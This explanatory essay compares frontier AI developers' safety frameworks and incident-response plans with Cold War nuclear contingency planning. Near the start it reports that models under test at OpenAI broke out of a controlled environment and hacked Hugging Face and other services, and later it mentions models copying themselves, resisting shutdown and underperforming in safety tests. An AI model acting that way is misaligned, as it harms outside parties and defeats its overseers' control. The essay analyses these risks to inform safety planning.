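# Response plans for unforeseen AI capabilities, compared with Cold War contingency planning

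## What a response plan is, and when a capability counts as unforeseen

A response plan is a document, written before an emergency, that specifies who will do what, on what signal and with what authority. During the Cold War, governments wrote and rehearsed such plans for a nuclear attack that never came. Britain kept its instructions in the Government War Book. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face a comparable task, and the question is whether they can commit in the same way to what they will do when a model turns out to be dangerous, even if the danger comes from an ability that nobody foresaw. The question became practical in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July, models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face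 and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### The parts of a response plan

A usable plan has five parts: a trigger (the observation that sets the plan in motion), a decision-maker, an action, the resources to carry it out, and a condition for standing down. Hospitals in England plan this way for major incidents, such as train crashes, under NHS England's *NHS Emergency Preparedness Resilience and Response Framework* (2022). The trigger is a standard message: "major incident – standby" means that the hospital may have to act, and "major incident declared – activate plan" means that it must. A director with the authority to allocate resources is always on call, so the hospital can bring in more surgeons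 without first reaching the chief executive. Authority that a named person holds in advance and can use without asking superiors is called pre-delegated authority. The hospital then mobilises extra staff and equipment, and can ask neighbouring hospitals for help. Ambulance crews alert the receiving hospitals once they have taken the last living casualty from the scene, and each hospital decides for itself when to stand down.

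The plan gives no numerical threshold for a "major" incident, so somebody has to judge. NHS England says there are "no precise, universal thresholds or triggers" and suggests only that local responders discuss the criteria beforehand, so that the person who decides is better informed and more confident. It also doesn't ask hospitals to plan separately for every kind of disaster. It asks them to prepare for the common consequences of emergencies and to add specific plans for the most worrying risks. This works because crashes, explosions and chemical leaks all injure people who need treatment at the same hospitals. It is much less obvious that dangerous AI capabilities share their consequences in this way, and much of the disagreement about plans for AI depends on whether they do.

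A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can write a plan at least as compact as the hospital's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes one. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring takes substantial resources, adding by OpenAI's estimate roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. The hospital's plan takes effect only when someone declares an incident, whereas OpenAI's rule leads to a pause unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's plan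 is less specific about how work restarts. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed each stopped job and decided individually whether to restart it.

A plan does not bind anyone by itself. A pre-commitment is a decision that someone makes in advance and also makes hard to abandon, for instance by putting it into law or by staking money or reputation on it. Hospitals in England are legally required to plan under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, whereas OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for itself and can rewrite it.

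### Preventing an emergency and responding to one

A response plan assumes that prevention has failed, as a hospital's plan for a railway crash does. AI developers put most of their published effort into prevention. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that their policies concentrate on testing models, holding back releases and restricting use, and neglect what organisations would do together if those measures failed. Even prevention that is 99% reliable is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system, Mengesha argues, so additional effort may do more good on response, though the paper does not call for less prevention. Without that effort, key people in a crisis would either be having crucial conversations for the first time or having them without knowing how the others reason.

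OpenAI's planning has since improved somewhat, at least on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. An alarm may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, response teams investigate and contain it, and the company works out whether it must report it to the authorities. This answers part of Mengesha's criticism, but not the main part, which concerns joint action. A duty to report an incident is much weaker than an agreement with other companies and governments about what each will do next.

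Prevention and response also overlap in AI development, with no close equivalent in the hospital. A developer that halts training because of a worrying test result is responding to a discovery within the company while preventing harm outside it. Response plans for AI therefore have to cover the months before release, including internal deployment, which is the use of a model within the company that made it.

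### Safety frameworks and capability tests

Developers make most of their promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the first framework appeared in September 2023 and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Three dangers recur in the frameworks: help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a model's development.

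Response plans center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each danger it tracks. A "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A "Critical" capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In hacking, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

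To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer first works out how the harm could happen, then builds tests for the abilities it would require. OpenAI starts with automated tests as proxies. A low score can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also uses outside evaluators and experts who try to bring out the dangerous behaviour by hand. It treats any single set of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools or instructions may later draw more out of the same model. When OpenAI cannot rule out a threshold, it may proceed as if the model had crossed it, as it did with Astra in August.

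Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google checks versions of a model for meaningful jumps in ability at the end of each round of late-stage training, and carries out a full assessment before the first release to outsiders. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, to leave a safety margin until the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and uses the results in a response plan. Google deliberately leaves part of that plan open. It may choose the specific protections only when a model reaches the dangerous level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would move the checks even earlier by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning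 (training by trial and reward) may continue.

All of these tests cover only capabilities that somebody has already described. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy, with an identifiable causal path leading to it and a test that measures the ability behind it. The last two criteria exclude anything that nobody has thought of. Google derives its levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and deems a model that reaches none of them acceptable for further development and release, so a model with a dangerous ability outside the list would pass. Google keeps looking for further areas of risk, and after the July incident OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". But a longer list can only narrow the gap, because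 a threshold has to be defined before a model can be tested against it.

### Three ways a capability can arrive

A dangerous capability can therefore reach a developer in one of three conditions:

- (a) The developer named the capability in advance and has a way to measure it. Astra's hacking ability is an example, since OpenAI had a written threshold and tested against it.
- (b) The developer named the capability, but it arrives early or by a route nobody planned for. The Hugging Face incident fits here: hacking was on OpenAI's list, but, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts, the models attacked an outside company during an internal test, without any instruction to target it.
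- (c) Nobody had put the capability into any safety framework or tested for it when it appeared. Only this is an unforeseen capability in the strict sense. It is hard to give a live example, because to describe one is to begin naming it.

Some capabilities are hard to classify. OpenAI keeps a further list of "Research Categories", which it regards as potentially dangerous but does not yet hold to full thresholds. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to underperform in safety tests. If one of these appeared now, it would belong under (b), because the developer would have a name for it and some idea of a response but no agreed point at which to act. Mengesha gives a harder case, in which a model copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself further. Each element has a name, but it is unclear how serious the combination is,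 and current frameworks have no explicit trigger for it.

Nuclear attack was mostly a matter of (a) and (b). After Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the test explosions that followed, governments could calculate the blast, heat and radiation that a bomb of a given size would produce at a given distance. They did not know when an attack would come, how much warning there would be, how many bombs would fall or where. The effects could also exceed predictions, which is (b). An American bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force and spread fallout over inhabited islands. At least one effect is a candidate for (c). Smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any target, but scientists did not set out how in detail until the early 1980s, so plans from earlier decades could not provide for it.

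The Cold War record is thus a much better guide to planning for a known danger whose timing is uncertain than for a danger no one has identified. Mengesha adds that nuclear safety has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so people in different organisations can quickly understand how bad an event is, whereas harms from AI often span several categories. For example, a cyberattack could disable the safety controls of a biology laboratory.

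The planner's difficulty is generally called deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. With ordinary risk, a planner can list the outcomes, multiply the loss in each by its probability, add up the products and choose the plan with the lowest total. Under deep uncertainty this method fails, either because people dispute the probabilities, which is common in (b), or because the list is missing an outcome, which is what (c) means. Mengesha writes that institutions that plan from a forecast anyway typically end up deadlocked, because they cannot agree on the forecast, or overconfident, because they agree on a wrong one. One alternative is Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test each candidate plan against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. This should help a good deal with (b) but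 less with (c), because analysts still have to think of the futures they test. Even so, a plan that holds up across very different imagined emergencies has a better chance of working in an unforeseen one.

### Four views and four disputed questions

People hold four broad views on response plans for frontier developers. The first is that each dangerous capability needs its own response, agreed in advance as an if-then commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". The second is that a plan should be capability-independent, setting roles, powers and first steps that apply whatever the capability turns out to be. The third is that developers must stay free to revise their commitments, because they learn as they go and their competitors keep advancing. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that such plans mainly reassure the public.

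These views differ on four questions, all of which evidence could at least partly answer. Can a plan specify when to act on a capability that nobody has named? Can exercises in which decision-makers rehearse a response to an invented emergency show whether a plan would work in a real one? Have developers followed their plans when a model reached a threshold? Who can hold a developer to its plan, and who else must act for the plan to succeed?

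## How governments wrote plans for nuclear attack

During the Cold War, British and American officials planned for nuclear attack in much the same order. They assumed a particular attack, listed what the government would have to do at each stage of a crisis, drafted the orders it would need, and chose people to act if its leaders were dead or out of reach. They then revised these plans for decades. They deliberately left some decisions open, usually the gravest ones.

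### The assumed attack

The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb could reach ten million tons, or ten megatons, which put in doubt Britain's civil defence system, modelled on the Blitz. The Cabinet's Home Defence Committee asked William Strath, head of the government's Central War Plans Secretariat, to work with a group of experts to assess what such bombs would do to the country. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall, 2026) describes the report the group delivered in March 1955. The group assumed that the Soviet Union would drop ten ten-megaton bombs, aimed mainly at large population centres. They estimated that an attack without warning would kill 12 million people and seriously injure another 4 million, together nearly a third of the population.

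Once the experts had decided what attack to assume, they could work out its consequences. Fallout from a single bomb would drift 100 to 200 miles, so almost all of Britain would be at risk of contamination. People would therefore have to leave the cities before an attack was imminent, but an early official evacuation might start an uncontrolled flight more dangerous than staying put. The government could not afford adequate shelters for everyone, so households and employers would have to provide their own and stock them for about a week. The method did not work for human behaviour. The experts could calculate the width of a crater, but they conceded that it was "impossible to forecast how the nation would react".

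American planners took the same approach in more detail. The Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) covered the period during and after a crippling attack. A companion, Mobilization Plan C, covered the three weeks before a war, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents. In the D-Minus scenario, missiles strike military targets as the sirens sound, and about two hours later Soviet aircraft arrive with most of the bombs. About 48 million Americans die, 12 million are injured but may recover, and about 120 million are unhurt. The planners traced the damage through the whole economy. The country would still have enough food, but broken transport would leave much of it in the wrong places. Coal-fired power stations would have fuel for at least 30 to 60 days, but many of their transmission lines would be down.

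The planners called this attack "representative" because other attacks could do damage on the same scale, and they did not claim to predict it. They described what the Soviet Union could do without guessing what it intended. Every department could then plan from the same scenario. Using a representative scenario resembles the advice to English hospitals to prepare for the common consequences of emergencies, and it is probably the most transferable part of the method. But such a scenario is only useful for the features that other emergencies share with it. An agency that relied on the two hours before the bombers arrived would have been poorly prepared for an attack mainly by missiles.

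British regional planners also used fixed scenarios. Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival* describes a 1966 exercise in which they imagined a two-megaton bomb that missed Bristol by about five miles and still killed 80,000 people. The scenario continued to the twentieth day, when flour mills and bakeries had no fuel and officials were considering feeding people pet food.

### Stages of alert

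In Britain, the Government War Book set out what ministers and officials would do in a war. Officials compiled the first edition in 1911, and by 1966 it had 16 chapters on military, civil, economic and diplomatic measures. Very few people could read it, as only 96 copies of the 1964 edition existed, according to Fox News.

According to The National Archives' *Cabinet Office*, the catalogue entry for the surviving files, the book had three parts. The first covered the period before the "Precautionary Stage", the second the stage itself and the third war. It sorted measures by the kind of decision that each would require:

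- Some security measures were so urgent that ministers would have to decide on them at the first threat of war.
- The principal measures of the Precautionary Stage would come into operation automatically once that stage had begun.
- Other measures in the same stage would each need a separate decision by the Cabinet.
- A last group would follow the outbreak of war.

Each department also kept its own war book, so a single decision at the centre could start work across the whole government without ministers having to approve every measure in a crisis. Declaring a major incident does the same for a hospital. The hard part of drafting was choosing which measures should follow automatically, since starting a stage would trigger all of its measures at once. People who rehearsed with the book argued about some of its contents, and one participant told a broadcaster, in remarks quoted by Fox News,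 that the censorship of private letters "always aroused a lot of debate".

Many of the listed measures would have been illegal in peacetime. Britain's wartime Emergency Powers Act had expired in 1946, so officials drafted a replacement. One government committee approved the bill in 1948, and another kept it under review. Officials assumed that the government would put the bill to Parliament at the start of an emergency, and that each main department would then issue its own defence regulations under it.

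### Orders written in advance

The United States went much further with pre-drafted instruments, meaning orders, laws or announcements that officials write beforehand and keep ready for signature. A civil defence exercise in 1955, Operation Alert, had shown that the President needed certain documents prepared in advance. The White House's *Emergency Action Papers* (1956) accordingly told agencies to identify the actions of "supreme national importance" and prepare the paperwork. The results became known as Presidential Emergency Action Documents. By 1959 the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization had a set procedure for writing them:

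1. A department submitted a short summary of an action that the President might need to take. A review group checked it against the planning assumptions and recommended that the office approve, change or reject it.
2. The department then wrote the full order, proclamation or bill. A cover sheet listed the conditions that had to hold before the President signed, such as an attack on the continental United States, and the agencies that would have to act. A separate statement cited the relevant laws and any wartime precedent.
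3. The office checked the text against the plan, the Bureau of the Budget collected comments from other agencies, and the Department of Justice reviewed its form and legality.
4. The President approved the document for planning purposes and kept it in an Emergency File, which had to be within reach at all times. Agencies stored numbered copies at the sites to which they would relocate.
5. Each document received a code word. If the President signed it, a message containing the code word would go out, and each agency would open a sealed envelope to find out which document the word referred to. It would then act "without further direction". The envelope had to be in a different safe from the documents.

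The planners sorted the documents by urgency. The President would consider "H-Hour" actions at once, even before any bomb had landed. These included proclaiming a national emergency and convening Congress. "D-Day" actions, such as an order making all men aged 18 to 46 liable for military service, would follow as soon as possible on the day of the attack. "Reserve" actions would wait until they were needed. A few other authorisations needed no signature during the emergency. For example, an executive order of October 1955 already empowered the head of the mobilization office to release strategic materials from the national stockpile if an enemy attacked.

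The drafters relied on statutes where these gave the President the necessary power. If no statute did, and waiting for Congress would endanger the country, they relied on the President's extraordinary powers under the Constitution and planned to ask for legislation afterwards. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that documents from the 1960s authorised the President to detain "dangerous persons", censor the press and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. The centre, which campaigns for more oversight of these powers, found no evidence that any administration had shown the documents to the relevant committees of Congress.

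The practice has nevertheless continued. The Brennan Center counts 56 such documents in effect in 2017, up from 48 a couple of decades earlier. None has leaked, and no President is known to have used one. A government can evidently keep such documents ready for decades, but that isn't evidence that they would work. Because the documents were secret, the people whom the orders would have affected most also had no chance to object.

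### Successors and delegated authority

Plans that relied on signed orders would fail if nobody was left to sign them. Britain had dealt with this problem before the Second World War by dividing the country into regions under Regional Commissioners, men of standing who were not politicians. A commissioner who lost contact with London, for whatever reason, could assume the full powers of civil government in the region. Subterranea Britannica traces the arrangement back to the General Strike of 1926, and planners kept the regional boundaries largely unchanged for about fifty years.

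The American plan set lines of succession and had federal officials outside Washington act on directives they already held until central control returned. *Ike's Plan to Let Business Leaders Take Over the Country* (Ye, 2004) reports that Eisenhower also secretly gave six private citizens authority to run major parts of the government in an emergency. One of them, Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, agreed to oversee communications after an attack. Plan D-Minus included an order, ready for signature, to create an Emergency Communications Agency, presumably the one Stanton was to run.

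The most dangerous authority Eisenhower delegated was over the use of nuclear weapons. Under the national security policy of 1956, quoted in *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (Wellerstein, 2020), only the President could decide whether to give such authority in advance. Eisenhower began with air defence over American territory, and National Security Archive researchers describe the use he allowed against incoming bombers as "almost automatic". On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and for the next three years he supervised the instructions for carrying it out.

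Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reconstructs the terms on which commanders could use nuclear weapons without the President's order. The attack had to be a major one of a listed kind, such as missiles launched at the United States from a submarine or a large assault on major American forces abroad, and there had to be no time, or no way, to consult the President. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise told the commander of the bomber force that retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States would be on the President's order unless immediate communication had become impossible. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the President or a successor. A February 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization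 for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, would have limited commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary and required them to report any use immediately.

Eisenhower spent much of his effort on the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving this power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet them in person and make sure they all understood the text the same way. He was trying to prevent anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". Even so, most scenarios in the final text did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a conventional invasion was overwhelming American forces. Burr finds this consistent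 with Eisenhower's view of deterrence, though Eisenhower had reservations about it.

These instructions allowed commanders to act but did not require them to. They were also secret for more than twenty years, so they could not show an enemy or the public that Eisenhower was bound to act. They are a clear case of pre-delegated authority, but not of pre-commitment. A company could delegate the power to stop a training run with much less worry, because it can restart the run if the alarm was false.

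### Berlin and the graduated response

Most of these plans covered a war or the days just before one. The Berlin plans of 1961 covered the steps by which a dispute might turn into a war, so they most resemble the thresholds in a modern safety framework. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the United States, Britain and France depended on land and air routes to reach it. The Soviet Union wanted to hand control of those routes to East Germany, which could then have closed them.

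Burr (2010) describes how Pentagon officials wrote out the possible Soviet and East German moves, the Western responses and the likely counter-moves. The result was so bulky that somebody named it the "Horse Blanket". It would have been useless in a crisis, so the officials cut it down to a "Pony Blanket", and in early October 1961 to a few pages that they called the "Poodle Blanket". Its responses came in four phases:

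- Phase I: if the Soviets or East Germans interfered with access, the allies would send small probes to test their intentions.
- Phase II: if the interference continued, the allies would apply pressure without fighting, for example through economic embargoes and naval harassment.
- Phase III: the allies would use conventional forces, beginning in the air, to show the Soviets that the conflict might escalate beyond anyone's control.
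- Phase IV: if the Soviets still encroached on vital interests, the allies would use nuclear weapons, from a few selective strikes up to general nuclear war.

President Kennedy adopted the sequence but declined to attach a timetable to it. He wrote to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, that no one could fix the time of each response in advance because no one could predict when the other side would act, how long each response would last, or what it would lead to (White House, 1961). His rule of thumb was to prepare the early responses thoroughly, start them, and sustain them long enough for the next to be ready. He also asked for precise procedures for controlling nuclear weapons, but Norstad would receive "specific directives" before moving to Phase IV.

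Other officials were also reluctant to make binding decisions. NATO (1961) instructed its commanders to write plans for Berlin but left governments to decide "at the time" whether to carry out even approved plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *United States Outline Plan on Berlin* (1961) proposed a single planning document for the whole government. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara replied the day after Kennedy's letter that the idea had much merit, but that practical considerations made him doubt it would be useful at that stage of the crisis.

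The vagueness came partly from uncertainty and partly from disagreement. NATO (1962) said that any preferred sequence "has to remain rather general", since the Soviets could begin in various ways. Several European governments also wanted to plan for early use of nuclear weapons, which they thought would deter an attack, while Kennedy and his advisers wanted to fight with conventional forces first. Burr shows that a group of American officials and allied ambassadors dealt with the dispute by describing Phase IV in very general language. This let everyone accept the document but left its most important question unanswered. A reader of any response plan should therefore ask whether a passage is vague because the future cannot be known or because the drafters did not settle an argument.

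Even with a short document, the person in charge could still fail to understand how everything fitted together. In July 1962, officials briefed Kennedy on the detailed military plans that NATO had built around the sequence. A White House aide recorded that Kennedy "never clearly understood" how they fitted into the whole, and his staff arranged a second briefing for August.

The Berlin Wall was a more serious failure of foresight. When East Germany closed the border in August 1961, Western governments had no plan for it. Their planners had chosen threats to Western access as the trigger for a response, and the Wall left that access largely intact while shutting East Germans in. A border closure was hardly far-fetched, and it happened in the city those governments were studying most closely. The Poodle Blanket, written two months later, still focused on access.

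In all these cases, leaders settled preparations, routine measures and the order of likely steps in advance, but they seldom committed themselves to acting. Even Plan D-Minus, which had proclamations ready for signature, assumed only "for planning purposes" that the President would sign them. In a real emergency, the President would decide which actions to take, how far to go, when and in what order. Britain's Cabinet reserved certain measures for separate decision, and Eisenhower gave up control of nuclear weapons only for as long as nobody could reach him. The Cold War plans are therefore a much better precedent for a company preparing a shutdown than for one promising to carry it out.

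### Revision, and what Eisenhower meant

The planners expected their documents to go out of date. British officials revised the War Book almost continuously. In the United States, the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization wrote to the department responsible for a document around each anniversary of its approval, and the department had 20 days to confirm the text or propose changes. The department had to check the document against current weapons, resources and assignments of responsibility, and consider whether the President might still realistically take the action it described.

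Sometimes a new assumption overturned a whole plan. After the Strath report, Britain built an underground headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire, code-named Burlington, where about 4,000 people could run the country during a war. Planners had expected about seven days' warning to move them there. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made them think they might get only two or three days, too few to staff the bunker fully. Missiles and more powerful warheads also made it risky to gather the government in one place.

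The planners therefore decided to disperse the government in small groups, under the code name Python. In 1966 they chose sites that had existing accommodation, were far from likely targets, offered protection from fallout and did not depend on the national power and water grids. These included a naval air station in Cornwall and a castle in Scotland, and one group would have gone to sea on a support ship or the royal yacht. The new arrangements took effect in May 1968, more than five years after the crisis that prompted them. In the meantime, the country's plan for its own government still assumed a warning period that officials no longer expected to have.

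Eisenhower made his best-known remark about planning on 14 November 1957, at a conference of the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of people from outside government who were training to fill senior federal posts in an emergency. He told them that army instructors before the First World War had taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine until reformers switched to maps of American terrain, which they thought more relevant to American soldiers. A few years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. He then repeated a saying he had heard in the army: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it will not happen the way anyone has planned. The first step, he said, is to throw out the plans and start again, but people who have not been planning cannot start intelligently.

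Eisenhower's own conduct doesn't fit the common use of his remark as a general dismissal of written plans. At the time, his officials were filling an Emergency File with orders for him to sign, and he would soon be correcting the nuclear instructions line by line. His point applies best to assumptions about how many bombs fall, where, and after how much warning. Working through one scenario may help people with another. The remark applies much less to legal powers and delegated authority, where the exact text matters and nobody can improvise it quickly. A commander cut off from Washington would have needed to know what the instructions permitted, however good the discussions that produced them.

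### What made drafting possible

Several conditions made this work possible, and frontier developers share only some of them.

The first was knowledge of what the weapons did, and governments learned even from tests that went wrong. *The Bravo Test and the Death and Life of the Global Ecosystem* (2015) reports that fallout from the Bikini explosion of 1954 killed a fisherman about 100 kilometres away. American officials later calculated that the fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed prompt evacuation or shelter to survive. A year after the test, Strath's group could estimate how far fallout would drift across Britain. An AI developer has no comparable data on the harm a new capability would cause.

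Planners also knew who their adversary was, so they could list the Soviet Union's bombers, missiles and submarines and update the list as intelligence arrived. The Soviets could also respond to these preparations. Kennedy told Norstad that they would take the nuclear threat seriously only if they believed NATO was ready to fight at a lower level first. A response plan for AI may deter people from misusing a model, but deterrence doesn't affect which capabilities emerge in training.

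Governments had much greater legal powers than any company has. American planners could draw on the National Security Act of 1947, the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950. They drafted orders to ration goods, requisition property, close borders and take over the work of any state government that could no longer function. An AI developer can stop its own computers and restrict its own model, but it can't order a competitor, a cloud provider or a customer to do the same.

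Wartime precedent also helped the planners. British officials started work on Cold War civil defence only three years after the Second World War ended, and they could reuse its regional commissioners and emergency legislation. American drafters had to cite any wartime precedent for each document and explain where they departed from it. AI developers have little to learn from besides the incidents of 2026.

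Governments kept paying for plans that they never used. For decades they employed permanent planning staffs and maintained bunkers and relocation sites, and every department had to keep its own documents current. Money was still limited, as Strath's group found when it considered shelters. After the Cold War the British government largely abandoned the War Book. In 2015 it told Parliament that the book had been replaced by arrangements under the Civil Contingencies Act, the law that now obliges hospitals to plan. According to Forces News, the head of the armed forces, Sir Rich Knighton, said in 2026 that the book was being revived.

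## The view that each dangerous capability needs a response agreed in advance

Kennedy settled the order of his responses over Berlin in advance, but he did not promise to carry them out. Supporters of if-then commitments want AI developers to promise to carry out the responses they plan. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer names a dangerous capability and the protections that a model with that capability would require. It then commits to delaying the model's release, and if necessary its development, until those protections are in place.

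Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which abilities they could handle safely with their existing protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. METR saw such policies as a first step that companies could take by themselves, not as a substitute for regulation.

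### Why decide before the danger appears

People who disagree about whether a danger is coming can still agree on what to do if it comes. METR hoped to persuade both those who wanted a moratorium on AI development and those who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops when dangerous abilities appear and otherwise continues. Karnofsky adds that both sides can accept the same commitment while expecting different results. Someone who thinks models will soon be able to help build weapons will expect the commitment to require important protections soon, while someone who doubts that they ever will can expect it to require little more than the tests.

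This is an advantage over planning from a forecast, which Mengesha warned tends to end in deadlock when people dispute it. But some of the disagreement returns when somebody has to choose the threshold. A person who thinks the danger is near will want the developer to act on weak evidence, while a sceptic will want strong evidence before committing any resources. Karnofsky concedes that the method is unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, because no test can fully rule out a dangerous ability.

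An early decision is also less exposed to commercial pressure. A developer that sets a threshold years ahead does not know which of its products the rule will delay. Once it has finished a model, it has spent the money, customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to release something similar, so almost everyone involved has a reason to doubt the evidence of danger. An early rule makes giving in to that pressure more visible, though it does not remove the pressure, because the company must break or change a published promise. METR therefore wanted policies to guard against "rushed or opaque" revisions.

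Developers have made similar points about themselves. OpenAI stresses that it published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the abilities in question, so that it could plan what to do as those abilities emerged. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refers more directly to commercial pressure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes public safety goals as a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Still, Karnofsky, who supports the idea, wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

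With a commitment in place, a developer also knows what to build and by when. If a company expects its models to reach a threshold in two years, it has two years to secure them against theft and to make their restrictions hard to evade. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety level in time. This may be the best of the arguments, because a company can't build good security in the week a test result comes in. American officials drafted their emergency orders in the 1950s for much the same reason.

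METR also hoped that voluntary policies would give regulators something to copy. Karnofsky imagined one or two years of voluntary commitments, then industry standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps two years after the paper. Governments moved at least that fast. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's law requires developers to follow the frameworks they write themselves, so each company still chooses its own thresholds.

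### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. It covered large-scale devastation caused by people misusing a model or by models acting autonomously against their designers' intent (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, with each level requiring stricter protections than the one below. Anthropic also promised to stop scaling up or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models grew faster than its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

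OpenAI's framework followed in December. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, so better safeguards could make a dangerous model eligible for release. It could develop a model further only if the score after safeguards was high or lower.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first framework in 2024. It defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks, and listed possible protections. But it did not say which protections each level required, and left the company to decide case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add measures such as more precise tests.

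By the time Karnofsky wrote, sixteen companies had said they would publish similar frameworks before a summit in France in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had one.

### Help with a biological weapon, step by step

Karnofsky illustrates the method with one danger, the possibility that a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. Only a small share of people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and very few of them want to. An expert might be able to coach a novice remotely by answering questions and looking at photographs of the work. A model that could do the same would in effect give every user an expert adviser. The danger also depends on safeguards outside the model, since strict enough controls on the sale of materials and made-to-order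 DNA might stop even a novice with excellent advice.

Karnofsky proposes that a model crosses the threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. This person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, but without them two teams of testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's current wording is less precise. Its lower threshold applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold applies to a model that can replace the world's scarce specialists in developing new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

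To find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, the ideal experiment would give novices the model, give a control group only textbooks and search engines, and see who produced a weapon. Nobody can run it, so testers use substitutes:

- They can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use harmless materials. These are informative but slow and expensive.
- They can have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by text message. This does not measure any existing model, but it shows which steps are hardest and when advice helps most. Testers can also turn the conversations into automated questions.
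- They can ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. In 2024 this was the most common kind of test. A model that fails is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons.

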